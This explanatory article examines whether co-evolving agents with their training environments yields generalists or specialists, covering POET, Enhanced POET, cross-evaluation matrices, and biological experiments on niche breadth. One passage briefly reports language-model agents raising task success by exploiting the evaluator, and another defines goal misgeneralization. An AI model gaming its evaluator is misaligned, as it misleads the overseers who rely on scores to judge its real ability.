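# Does co-evolving agents with their environments produce generalists or specialists?

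## What is being evolved, and what counts as a generalist

In artificial intelligence, co-evolution means training a program in an environment while each changes in response to the other. The idea comes from biology. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, gives the example of gazelles, which create a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs in turn create one for the microorganisms that live inside them. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey by Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), applies the term only when at least two parts of a system keep reshaping each other's further evolution, so two programs that merely exchange messages do not qualify. Part of the appeal is that people are slow at designing training tasks by hand, and a program that has mastered a fixed set of tasks has nothing more to learn from them.

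Experiments have produced conflicting results. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) evolved simulated two-legged walkers together with obstacle courses and reported no universal "generalists", only walkers that mostly suited their own courses. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) trained one agent on hundreds of thousands of games and reported that it could score in every test level that a human could solve. Scoring in a level is a lower standard than solving it, and much of the apparent contradiction comes from such differences in what the researchers counted as general, as well as in which programs each system kept and how much its worlds varied.

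### Agents, levels and returns

An agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions. Its rule for choosing is its policy. In most of this literature the policy is a neural network, so to improve the agent is to change the network's numerical weights. After each action the environment supplies a reward, which is a single number, and the return is the total of these rewards. Researchers usually count later rewards for somewhat less, so that the agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of

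r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1.

For example, Wang and colleagues gave a walker 130 times the distance it moved forward at each step, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its motors, and subtracted 100 points for a fall. They considered a course solved when the walker reached the far end with a score of at least 230. Each course is a level, meaning one specific instance of an environment, as a single maze would be. A level usually has a compact description, such as a list of gap widths and stump heights, which a program can edit to make new levels without human help.

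There are two broad ways to improve an agent. Evolution makes copies with random changes, called mutations, tests them, and keeps the ones that score best. Reinforcement learning lets a policy act, estimates which actions led to higher returns, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. The distinction is not sharp. Wang and colleagues improved their walkers with evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered versions of one network and shifts its weights towards the better ones, but they remark that any reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle have been used instead. A paper may therefore describe agents as co-evolving with their environments even if the agents never mutated or reproduced.

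### The co-evolutionary loop

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, the forerunner of the 2020 system, described their method as pairing the generation of challenges with the optimisation of agents to solve them. Most later systems run some version of the same cycle:

1. Test the current agents on the current levels and record their returns.
2. Make new levels, often by copying one that an agent already handles well and altering it at random.
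3. Filter the new levels. The system discards those that are too easy to teach anything and those that are hopelessly hard, and it may also favour levels unlike the ones it already has.
4. Improve the agents on the levels that remain.
5. Start again, with changed agents and changed levels.

The result depends largely on which levels the filter keeps. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) set three conditions for a useful level: the agent does not yet fully succeed on it, the agent can improve on it efficiently, and the right behaviour there does not conflict with the right behaviour elsewhere. The last condition bears directly on generalists. If a red door leads to the exit in one maze and to a trap in another, and nothing else tells the mazes apart, no single policy can be right in both, although a separate specialist could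 easily solve each one.

Without steps 1 and 3, the loop becomes domain randomization, in which an agent trains on levels drawn from a fixed random distribution. The levels vary, but they don't adapt to what the agent has learned.

Besides the terrain, the opponent or the objective can change. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) keeps the physics of its environments fixed and uses a language model to write new reward functions, each with its own policy. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes environments for language-model agents that add harder tasks, longer horizons and new tools as the agents improve. Clune doubts that changing only the opponent can lead very far, because no amount of self-play at Go or virtual soccer will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

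The loop doesn't specify which agent trains on a new level. POET pairs every level with its own agent, but a different system may train the same agent on every level. Both are co-evolution by any of the definitions above, and it would be surprising if they produced the same kind of agent.

### One generalist or a portfolio of specialists

A specialist does well on one level, or on a narrow group of similar ones, and poorly on the rest. A generalist is a single agent that does well on many levels, including levels it did not train on. A portfolio is a set of specialists that together cover many levels, although no member does so alone. Portfolios cause much of the confusion in this field. A press summary such as "the system solved hundreds of courses" could describe either a portfolio or a generalist.

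Specialisation has advantages. *Economy of Minds* (2026) compares language-model agents in a system that runs auctions among them. An agent that only had to find company filings evolved increasingly exact instructions about the company, filing type and fiscal period. An agent with the full set of tools had to handle all such concerns at once, and so had less of an advantage in any one situation.

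A portfolio can also do some of a generalist's work if something chooses well among its members. In a simple card environment, Bolouri and colleagues froze 15 of their evolved policies and trained another policy only to switch between them, using ten tasks that had not been part of the evolution. After 10,000 episodes, the switching policy did better in paired comparisons than policies trained from scratch on the same tasks for 20,000, so the specialists had learned something reusable. But the switching policy still needed thousands of episodes of practice, whereas the strongest claims about generalists concern what an agent can do on its first attempt at a new level.

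### One task or one goal

"A single goal" can mean that an agent is skilled at only one task, or that it is skilled at many tasks and pursues the same end in all of them. An agent's range of skills and its number of goals vary independently. Every walker in the POET experiments had the same goal, to move forward quickly without falling, but the walkers still specialised because each course required a different way of moving.

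Earlier game-playing agents show the opposite combination. Stooke and colleagues point out that these agents could handle unfamiliar maps and compete with top human professionals, but their goal was the same in training and testing, and changing it could make them fail catastrophically. Their own agent was given a description of its goal along with its observations, and the goal changed from game to game. One game might reward it for holding a purple sphere, another for staying out of an opponent's sight.

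An agent with broad skill under one fixed goal may still have learned a different goal, similar to the intended one, that required the same behaviour in training. This error is known as goal misgeneralization. A high score on new levels does not rule it out unless the two goals require different behaviour on some of those levels.

### How to measure generality

The most informative record is a cross-evaluation matrix, a table of every agent's score on every level. The diagonal entries show how well each agent does on the level it trained on, and the others show how well its skill transfers to other levels. In the invented example below, a score of 1.0 means the agent solved the level.

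| | Wide gaps | Tall stumps | Steep slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The portfolio solves all three levels, since every column contains a 1.0, but no single agent solves more than one, since each row contains only one 1.0. Reporting only the diagonal would show perfect scores and hide this specialization.

Scaling matters when reading such a table. Bolouri and colleagues rescale each column so that the best policy in the population gets 1 and the worst gets 0, because their evolved rewards have no common unit. A 1 in their matrix therefore marks the best available policy, which may not be a good one. Wang and colleagues instead divide each score by 230, the number of points that counts as a solution, so a score of 1 means the policy solved the environment.

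A matrix of training levels also doesn't show how an agent performs on new ones. To measure that, researchers set levels aside before training and report the agent's average score on these held-out levels. Stooke and colleagues explain that levels with large possible scores dominate the average, and that failing completely on a rare kind of level barely changes it. An agent can also have a good average without solving any level. If the table included an Agent D that scored 0.7 on all three levels, it would average 0.7, against 0.4 for each specialist, but solve none of the levels.

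The worst-case score is stricter than an average, since no average over the same levels can be lower. But if even one level is impossible, every agent has the same worst case, and the score can no longer show progress. Regret avoids this problem because it is the best return achievable on a level minus the agent's return. On an impossible level the two are equal, so regret is zero. The best achievable return is usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate it.

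As a compromise, Stooke and colleagues scale an agent's scores against the best that known agents can do, sort them from lowest to highest, and compare only the lower half. One agent is better than another if it does at least as well at every point of that lower half and strictly better at some point. By this rule, Agent D beats Agent A, whose lower half runs from 0.0 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues define "more general" differently: an agent must pass some threshold on more tasks than its rival and also match the rival on every task the rival passes. With a threshold of 0.6, Agent D passes three levels and Agent A passes one, but D scores below A on wide gaps, the one level A passes, so neither is more general under this definition. Jiang and colleagues add that some domains may have no most general agent at all, such as games where strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper,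 scissors.

Under their definition, a generalist must do at least as well as a specialist in the environment where the specialist was trained. This can be tested directly. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) pitted agents from a co-evolving curriculum against specialists trained on the test level itself, in a laser-tag game and on Formula 1 tracks.

Some figures in this literature measure the whole system and give no evidence about any one agent. Wang and colleagues count how many new environments a run creates and eventually solves, but that count would rise just as fast if a different walker solved each one. Jiang and colleagues object that a process stuck on endless variations of a maze could raise such a count without any gain in general ability. Zong and colleagues make a related complaint about current language-model systems, where task success can rise even when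 agents are exploiting the evaluator or have overfitted to their training partners. They recommend testing agents against earlier versions and with evaluators held out of training, alongside fixed benchmarks.

### Two expectations

Clune argued in 2019 that the fastest route to general AI might be an algorithm that produces it, rather than people building it piece by piece. Such an AI-generating algorithm would automatically search for network designs, learning rules and training environments. Clune thought the environments were the least understood of the three and probably the hardest. The main argument is that Darwinian evolution has already produced the human mind this way, without aiming for intelligence. Organisms evolved to survive in their niches, and their presence opened further niches. By analogy, an algorithm that keeps generating challenges and solutions should eventually generate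 a challenge that only a general intelligence can meet.

Clune did not expect the other inhabitants of such a system to be generalists. If the system can describe a wide enough range of environments, one run might contain water, desert and mountain worlds, each with its own kind of agent. An agent might move from one water world to a similar one but never directly to a mountain world. Clune considered this a strength because many lines of development run in parallel and only some of them need to succeed. Clune also suggested, in one sentence of the essay, adding an explicit pressure towards generalists, perhaps a reward for solving as many niches as possible.

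Jiang and colleagues also hope for open-ended learning, but they warn that a co-evolving ecosystem "may constitute a large population of agents specialized to specific challenges". They would aim from the start for a single agent that, over time, matches or beats any other in generality. They also want the challenges tied to tasks that people care about, because an agent that can do anything in Minecraft still cannot drive a car.

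The two positions are closer than they appear. Clune needs only one generalist in the population, so a run that produces only specialists counts against the idea only if at least one of its environments was rich enough to demand general ability, and a two-dimensional obstacle course is hardly that rich. Jiang and colleagues can reply that a designer could select for breadth directly instead of waiting for an environment that may never appear. They disagree on two empirical questions: whether breadth ever appears when each agent is rewarded only for success in its own environment, and how reliably it appears when a single agent has to train on every environment.

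## Varied environments that do not adapt: microbes and walking robots

Evolutionary biologists studied versions of both questions decades before anyone built a co-evolving AI system. In most of their models and experiments, conditions vary but do not respond to how well the organisms are doing, much as in domain randomization, so any breadth that evolves comes from variety alone.

### Fitness sets and grain

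Much of this work goes back to a theory from the 1960s. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, plotted each possible type of organism by its fitness (roughly, how fast it multiplies) in each of two habitats. These points form the fitness set. The set is convex if the types that do moderately well in both habitats lie above the straight line between the two specialists, and concave if they lie below it. Levins expected the set to be convex when the habitats differ little compared with what one organism can tolerate, and to become concave as the habitats grow less alike.

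The outcome also depends on grain, meaning how much of the variation one individual meets. In a fine-grained environment it meets many patches of both habitats during its life, so its success is an average. If a share p of the patches belongs to habitat 1, and W₁ and W₂ are its fitness in the two habitats, selection maximises

pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂

In a coarse-grained environment each individual spends its life in one habitat, and its descendants may find themselves in the other. Growth then multiplies from generation to generation, and selection maximises

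W₁ᵖ × W₂¹⁻ᵖ

Suppose a specialist scores 1.0 at home and 0.2 away, and a generalist scores 0.7 in both habitats. In a lineage that never leaves the specialist's home, the specialist wins by 1.0 to 0.7. This is roughly the situation of each POET walker on its own course. With equal exposure to both habitats, the specialist averages 0.6 and loses. If success multiplies over generations, the geometric mean is the relevant average, and the specialist's falls to √(1.0 × 0.2), or about 0.45. The specialist wins on the arithmetic average only if p, the share of exposure spent at home, is above 62.5%, the point where p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.7. On the geometric mean, the threshold rises to about 78%. If only the worst habitat counted, the generalist would win at any mixture of the two. Scoring by the worst habitat is close to the aim of ACCEL, a method that trains one agent on the levels where it falls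 short.

The generalist in this example lies above the line between the two mirror-image specialists, which passes through 0.6 in both habitats. If the generalist scored only 0.5, it would fall below that line and the set would be concave. Either specialist would then have a higher arithmetic average than the generalist under equal exposure, and if one habitat were more common, the specialist for that habitat would be best. When the habitats alternate over time, the generalist still beats either specialist alone, by 0.5 to 0.45, but a population made up half of each specialist would average 0.6 in every generation. Levins therefore predicted a mixture of specialists in this case, in effect a portfolio. Every generation favours one of the two types, so something has to keep the mixture near half and half. Levins claimed only that real populations should lean towards the optimum.

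A second model gave similar results. In it, an organism divides a fixed amount of fitness among many environments. If the environments form a fine mosaic in space, the best division puts everything into the most common one. If they follow each other in time, the best division matches their frequencies, so an environment that occurs 30% of the time gets 30% of the fitness. Levins trusted conclusions that held across models with different simplifications.

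### What generality costs

Levins's calculations assume a trade-off between habitats. They would not explain why specialists exist if one organism could score 1.0 in both, and biologists have had trouble showing that such organisms are impossible. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, reviewed the evidence on viruses and found that fitness in one host can be negatively correlated, positively correlated or uncorrelated with fitness in another. A 2017 review, *Evolution of Ecological Niche Breadth*, also casts doubt on trade-offs as the usual limit on niche breadth.

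The results may be mixed partly because laboratory organisms often start out badly adapted. Visher and Boots describe work on yeast in which metabolic functions trade off only at an outer limit, the Pareto front, where any gain in one function means a loss in another. A strain well inside that limit can improve at everything at once. Similarly, generalists of the bacterium *E. coli* at first adapted to several food sources as fast as specialists did, then fell behind. A generalist can therefore appear to have no disadvantage simply because the experiment ended too soon.

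Generalists can also do worse than specialists without any direct trade-off between habitats. A lineage that spends half of its generations in a habitat is selected for doing well there only half as much, so mutations that help in that habitat spread less reliably and harmful ones build up. Biologists call this mutation accumulation, and it is hard to tell apart from a direct trade-off. In a long-running experiment, *E. coli* adapted to a new food source for 20,000 generations and lost ability on others. Most of the losses came soon after the gain, as expected from a direct trade-off, and lineages with high mutation rates had lost no more than the rest. But when other researchers tested the bacteria after 50,000 generations, on a wider range of nutrients, the high-mutation lineages had lost more, which points to accumulation.

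Draghi (2021), in *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs*, simulated a case where a perfect generalist was possible. Separate sets of 100 genetic sites determined fitness in a common habitat, A, and a rare one, B, and no site affected both. Organisms could evolve an aversion to B, but each time they turned it down they ran a risk c of dying while they searched again. If organisms encounter B with frequency p, and their fitness is a in habitat A and b in habitat B, avoiding B pays when

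(1 − c)(1 − p)a > (1 − p(1 − c))b

With p at 25% and c at 10%, for example, this happens once fitness in A is about 15% higher than in B. Such a gap can arise on its own, because more of the population lives in A and selection there is stronger. The effect was much larger when the two sets of sites rarely recombined. Organisms with a mutation useful in B then competed with organisms that had mutations useful in A, and tended to lose. Populations that specialised in this way stayed specialised, even though a generalist would have done better.

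### What evolved in the laboratory

To test these ideas, biologists keep populations for many generations in constant conditions, in conditions that fluctuate over time, or in several places with different conditions. Rees Kassen reviewed the early experiments in 2002. Constant conditions usually promote specialists and variable ones promote generalists, according to the introduction to *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes* (2023), a yeast experiment. The introduction also describes exceptions, in which populations adapted to constant conditions but failed to respond to variable ones.

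Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, got close to the textbook result. They let a mosquito parasite evolve on one of four genetically uniform mosquito lines, on a mixture of the four, or on the four in alternation. After 13 generations they tested the parasites on every line, a small cross-evaluation. Parasites that had evolved on a single line infected that line best and the others worst. Parasites from the mixed and alternating hosts had intermediate success on all four, so they gained breadth but infected each line less well than its specialist did.

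Other generalists have shown no such disadvantage. *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments* reports on nematode worms that evolved in uranium, in salt, or in alternation between the two. In each pollutant, the alternating worms were at least as fertile as the worms that had evolved in it alone. Viruses that alternated between two kinds of host cell had earlier shown the same pattern. Fruit flies only partly fitted the theory in *Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations* (2014). Constant temperatures did not produce specialists and spatial variation did not produce generalists, but flies from a regime that varied over time were more fecund at every temperature than flies from the other regimes.

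Visher and Boots cite a meta-analysis that may explain part of the disagreement. Trade-offs appeared most often in uniform environments, in environments that varied over space instead of time, and in longer experiments. When an environment varies over space, a population can stay in one place and experience only the conditions there. Populations that had to reproduce in two environments often evolved adaptations that worked in both. In *Spatial heterogeneity lowers rather than increases host-parasite specialization*, however, bacteria and the viruses that infect them evolved in subpopulations linked by migration, and differences between places reduced specialisation and favoured generalists that had a fitness disadvantage. The bacteria and viruses were also evolving in response to each other, so spatial variation was not the only pressure on them.

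Whether generalists seem to be at a disadvantage also depends on what they are compared with. In *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, *E. coli* evolved while the temperature switched slowly or quickly between 15 and 43°C, and a strain counted as a generalist if its relative growth rate rose significantly at both temperatures. A strain can meet that definition and still grow more slowly than a specialist at either temperature.

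### How fast conditions change

In Kassen's review, the outcome also depends on how fast the environment changes. When temperatures fluctuate very slowly or very quickly relative to a generation, populations tend to adapt much as they would to a constant environment. Fluctuations at moderate speeds select for generalists with intermediate performance across temperatures.

Simulated agents also do best when their environment changes at an intermediate rate. In *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) compared agents whose conditions varied only during each evaluation with agents whose conditions also changed from one generation to the next. The second group did better, especially at a moderate rate of change. According to Milano and colleagues, new conditions help behaviour-altering mutations survive, but the conditions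 must last long enough for the rest of the genome to adjust. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) reports that changing the conditions every 20 or 50 generations led to better agents than changing them every generation.

If the environment changes too fast, populations may adapt in other ways than by becoming good at everything. In a model in *Global geometry of the genotype-phenotype map illuminates a trade-off* (2026), fitness came close to its maximum only when the environment switched at long intervals. Frequent switching favoured genotypes that could easily mutate into a form suited to the other environment. Such a lineage recovers quickly after each switch, even if no individual does well in both environments. In *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025), rapid change favours simpler classes of solutions. A complex class may contain the best match for every environment, but the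 environment changes again before that match becomes common. Consistent with this, the neural networks in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) evolved less complex structures in a world with four seasons than in worlds with one or two.

Evolving in static conditions first may help agents cope with change later. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), agents that evolved in static conditions before moving to changing ones kept larger networks than agents that evolved in changing conditions throughout. They also had an advantage later, particularly when the changes were unpredictable. Gradual change might also help, because populations may adapt to it through mutations of smaller effect, which have fewer side effects on other traits. *Adaptation to different rates of environmental change in Chlamydomonas* (2009) raises this possibility for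 a single-celled alga.

Variation among members of a population at any one time matters too. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (2025) shows mathematically that the way a population samples different small environments can favour generalists, even if the long-term average environment stays the same.

### One controller for many bodies

In *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, Triebold and Yaman (2023) varied the bodies of simulated robots instead of their terrain. A controller has to cope with longer legs just as it has to cope with a steeper slope. The main tasks were Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot like those in POET; Walker2D, another two-legged robot; Ant, a four-legged robot; and CartPole, a cart that has to balance a pole. The controllers were small neural networks, with 584 weights for Bipedal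 Walker. They received no information about the body's dimensions and their weights stayed fixed during use, so one way of moving had to work for every body.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take one body from a training set of 1, 16, 25, 49 or 64 bodies and test a population of networks on it.
2. Shift the search towards the weights that scored best, using an evolution strategy.
3. Test the best network on every body in the set, and save it if its average is the highest so far. Move on to the next body.
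4. If progress stops for a set number of generations, remove the bodies on which the saved network scores more than one standard deviation below its average.
5. After evolution on the remaining bodies ends, start again from scratch on the ones removed, with a new network.

For Bipedal Walker, the 64 bodies form an eight-by-eight grid, with leg lengths from 5 to 19 in steps of 2 and leg widths from 22 to 29 in steps of 1, all in the simulator's units. Triebold and Yaman gave each run up to 5,000 generations and repeated each condition 30 times. They compared specialists trained only on the simulator's default body with generalists trained on the 64 bodies. The table reverses the paper's signs so that higher scores are better, and "good" is their threshold for adequate control.

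| Task | Good | Specialist, default body | Generalist, default body | Specialist, wide test set | Generalist, wide test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 800 | near maximum | near maximum | 420 | 765 |
| Bipedal Walker | 250 | higher | lower | −9 | 140 |
| Ant | 1,800 | 1,482 | 562 | 132 | 1,507 |
| Walker2D | 1,800 | 2,420 | 843 | 203 | 729 |

On the default body, the generalists scored 62% lower than the specialists for Ant and 65% lower for Walker2D. On the wide test set, the generalists scored higher than the specialists in every task, but none of their averages reached the "good" threshold. The number of bodies that a controller handled well rose from 14 to 112 for Ant but stayed below 30 for Walker2D with every training set. Ant's scores are also hard to compare across bodies, because taller bodies take bigger steps and earn more points for the same skill.

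Many of these generalists belonged to a small set of controllers, each responsible for its own group of bodies. With 64 training bodies, a run produced an average of 2.5 controllers for Bipedal Walker, 2.3 for Ant and 3.1 for Walker2D. CartPole was the only task that never needed more than one controller.

Triebold and Yaman attribute the loss on the default body to a trade-off between specialising and generalising, but as with the bacteria, weaker selection could explain some of it. A specialist spends all 5,000 generations on one body, whereas 64 bodies get fewer than 80 generations each. The networks also had only 10 or 20 hidden neurons, and a larger network, or one with information about its legs, might have lost less. The body changed every generation, which is faster than the rate that gave Milano and colleagues their best results.

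In a follow-up, *The Effect of Training Schedules on Morphological Robustness and Generalization*, Barba, Yaman and Iacca (2024) trained controllers for Bipedal Walker on leg lengths from 7 to 17 and widths from 24 to 44 (parts of the paper swap the two labels). They tested the controllers inside that range and also outside it, on lengths of 3 to 6 and 18 to 21 and widths of 16 to 23 and 45 to 52. Controllers trained on bodies drawn evenly from the training range scored 254 inside it. The best score outside the range was 36, from a schedule that drew mostly on bodies at the edges of the range, which were the most like the test bodies. That schedule scored 219 inside the range, the lowest of the sampling distributions they compared. Introducing bodies in order of size instead of at random raised the score inside the range from 217 to 249 but made no significant difference outside it. Varied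 training therefore helped mostly with bodies between those the controllers had trained on, and much less with bodies beyond them.

Barba and colleagues also let the training respond to the controller. They used a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option works best, to choose the next body according to whether earlier choices had raised the average score. On Bipedal Walker, it favoured bodies on which the controller could still improve rather than the hardest ones. This significantly raised the score outside the training range on Walker2D, from 562 to 757, but the differences on Bipedal Walker and Ant were not significant. The algorithm could choose only from a fixed set of bodies, so it could not make a new one when the existing ones stopped being useful.

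## POET: walkers evolved together with obstacle courses

POET makes its own training levels, unlike the training schedule that Barba and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues started it with one untrained walker on flat ground. POET then added courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and trained a separate walker on each.

POET builds on minimal criterion coevolution, a 2017 method by Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley in which mazes and maze-solving neural networks evolve together. A network can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can if at least one network solves it. The mazes became more complex over time, but nothing pushed a network to improve once it had solved a maze. The method also discarded any maze slightly too hard for the current networks, even if they could have learned to solve it with a little training. POET trains its agents between rounds of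 reproduction, so it can keep courses that no walker has solved yet.

### How a run proceeds

The walker has a motor at each hip and knee. Its network receives 24 numbers, ten of which are distance readings of the terrain, and passes them through two layers of 40 units to set the four motors. In the 2019 version, a course is a short list of numbers that gives the ranges of stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The system draws individual obstacles at random from those ranges and stores the random seed so it can reproduce each course exactly.

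A run consists of these steps:

1. **Mutation.** A course can have offspring once its walker scores at least 200 on it, which usually means that the walker reaches the end. POET copies such courses and changes some of their numbers slightly, for example by 0.2 for stump height or 0.4 for gap width. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker.
2. **Minimal criterion.** POET keeps a new course only if that walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy.
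3. **Novelty ranking.** POET compares the numbers that describe each remaining course with those of every current and past course. Its novelty is the average distance to the five most similar ones. The most novel courses come first.
4. **Admission.** POET tries all current walkers on each new course, gives the course the best one, and checks the limits of 50 and 300 again, since another walker may find the course too easy. It admits a limited number of courses. If there are then too many active courses (more than 20 in 2019), the oldest go into an archive and their walkers stop training.
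5. **Optimisation.** Every walker trains on its own course.
6. **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tests whether any walker would do better on another course than the walker already there.

Optimisation happens in every iteration and the other steps only occasionally. In Enhanced POET, new courses appear every 150 iterations and transfers every 25.

For the optimisation step, POET uses evolution strategies. It adds random noise εᵢ to a walker's weights θ to make 512 altered copies, and then updates the weights:

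θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the noise, α is the learning rate, and E is the score on the walker's own course. The formula includes no other course, so a change that gains one point on that course and loses a hundred everywhere else counts as an improvement.

### What transfers achieve

In a transfer attempt, POET tests the other walkers on the target course, both as they are and after one training step there. If the best of them beats the course's current walker, a copy replaces that walker and the original stays on its own course.

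A 2019 example shows how transferring walkers between courses can help. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of its course with small stumps and copied the walker there. The copy kept stumbling at first, but after several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it kept improving and reached a score of 349. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off and trained the crouching walker on flat ground for another 3,000 iterations, it never stood up, and its score reached only 309.

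In three full runs, about half of the transfer attempts replaced the resident walker. The runs also produced courses that Wang and colleagues classed as extremely challenging, along with walkers that solved them. These courses had stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5, compared with 2, 3 and 1 in the standard hard version of the same simulator. In three more runs without transfers, no walker solved a course of this class.

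### Novelty as a new order of walkers

The 2019 system could only vary a few types of obstacle, so it would eventually run out of new courses. In Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues replaced the list of numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the ground height there. Mutations can add units and connections to this network, so the terrain can become steadily more intricate. These courses have no stump heights or gap widths to compare, so the system needed another measure of novelty.

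The new measure compares courses by how walkers perform on them. The system runs all current and archived walkers on each course and clips very low and very high scores, which removes differences among walkers that fail outright and among those that do very well. It then replaces the scores with ranks, scaled from −0.5 for the worst walker to 0.5 for the best. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

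The invented example below has three walkers, one of which walks with a leg raised. Wang and colleagues use such a walker in their illustration, where it wastes energy on flat ground but can step over high stumps. Each cell gives the score followed by the scaled rank.

| | Flat ground | Gentle hills | Tall stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walker | 280 (0.5) | 250 (0.5) | 60 (−0.5) |
| Careful walker | 240 (0) | 220 (0) | 120 (0) |
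| Leg-raising walker | 200 (−0.5) | 180 (−0.5) | 210 (0.5) |

The hills look different from the flat ground and lower every score, but the walkers rank in the same order on both courses, so the distance between the courses is zero. The stumps reverse the order, so their distance from the flat ground is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A run that already had the flat course would therefore give the stumps priority over the hills.

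Wang and colleagues reason that a new ranking of the walkers probably means a new kind of challenge, because the skills that worked on other courses no longer decide which walker does best. The measure doesn't depend on any information about obstacles and would work equally well for mazes or driving. It also steers a run towards courses that favour different walkers. If the walkers ranked in the same order on every course, all courses would be at distance zero from each other and none would count as novel. However, the measure is used only to choose courses, and walkers get no reward for being unusual.

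On the old type of course, the new, more general measure needed 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to reach the same variety and difficulty. A stricter transfer rule saved about a fifth of the computation. It requires a newcomer to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after one training step on the course. The share of attempts that replaced the resident fell from 50% to 22%, which suggests that many replacements under the old rule were due to lucky scores.

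### Courses that direct training could not solve

A full run of Enhanced POET, with 40 active courses, lasted 60,000 iterations and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Some of the resulting walkers could cross very jagged ground or brace for landing after a long fall.

To test whether co-evolution was necessary, Wang and colleagues took three of the courses solved in each of five runs. They picked the course with the lowest initial score from the first tenth, the middle and the last tenth of the solved courses. They then trained new walkers directly on each of these 15 courses, using either evolution strategies or PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tried a hand-made curriculum that began with flat ground and raised the terrain to its full height in steps of 2%. Each method had five attempts per course. The computing budget matched what POET had spent on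 the course and its direct ancestors, including transfer attempts into them.

These methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the later ones, and none of the direct training runs solved a late course. Direct training had also failed in the 2019 experiments, where the best of five walkers scored 18, 40 and 14 on three of POET's courses, far below the 230 needed for a solution. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and none for standing still.

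The comparison favours POET in one way, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. Nobody knows how many courses direct training could solve that POET could not. But the same training algorithm failed on a late course when used alone and succeeded as part of POET, so training on other courses helped. Success here means that one walker finished one course, which doesn't show how that walker would do on others.

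### The 80-by-80 matrix

The evidence on breadth is in an appendix to the 2020 paper. Wang and colleagues took the first 80 courses that one run had created and solved, and tested the walker from each course on all 80. The results form a matrix shaded from white (a score of zero or less) to black (solved). The diagonal is all black because the matrix includes only courses that their own walkers had solved.

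The area above the diagonal shows walkers on courses newer than their own. It is mostly white, with some light grey close to the diagonal, so walkers made a little progress on courses slightly newer than their own and almost none on much newer ones. Newer courses tend to be harder, and walkers from early courses had never trained on anything like them.

The 3,160 entries below the diagonal show walkers on courses older than their own. These walkers had only limited success, which is the more surprising result because a walker that can cross lava-like ground might be expected to manage an earlier, easier course. No walker solved most of the 80 courses.

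Two processes could produce this pattern. Each new course begins with a copy of a walker that did well on an older one, so some walkers may have lost skills that their ancestors had. The family tree of courses also has many deep branches, so an older course on a distant branch may pose a challenge that a walker's ancestors never met. Comparing each walker's scores on its ancestral courses with its scores on other old courses could distinguish these explanations, but the published matrix orders courses only by age. The matrix also comes from a single run and includes only courses from that run.

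The walkers had another reason to specialise. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out that POET's walkers respond to the same situation in the same way every time. A walker that has solved a course will therefore always solve it, however complicated the course is. It only has to get through one exact sequence of obstacles, so its way of walking doesn't need to work if the gaps are moved. The single agent trained by ACCEL rarely completed the hardest courses from POET's 2019 runs.

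### Why transfers do not add up to a generalist

Transfers might favour generalists, since a walker that can handle many courses has many chances to spread. *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020), which introduced a version of POET for simple video games, expresses the hope that regular transfers would leave agents no time to overfit to their own levels.

Walkers often move between courses. If POET tries to transfer a walker to each course every 25 iterations and 22% of attempts succeed, a course receives a new walker about once every 110 iterations. Many walkers therefore have ancestors that trained on several courses.

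To carry out transfers, POET tests all active walkers on all active courses, filling in a cross-evaluation matrix many times in every run. But it uses only the highest score in each column, which identifies the best walker for that course. It never calculates the average along each row, where a generalist would stand out. Agent D in the first section's table, with 0.7 on every course, would lose to the resident specialist on all three courses and never spread. On a course of its own, it would keep its place only until another walker scored higher there. After a transfer, the copy trains only on its new course and can lose the skills it needed on the old one.

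In the biological experiments where alternating conditions produced generalists, a lineage that could no longer cope with earlier conditions left fewer descendants when those conditions returned. By contrast, a POET walker never has to return to a course its ancestors left, and no walker trains on an archived course again.

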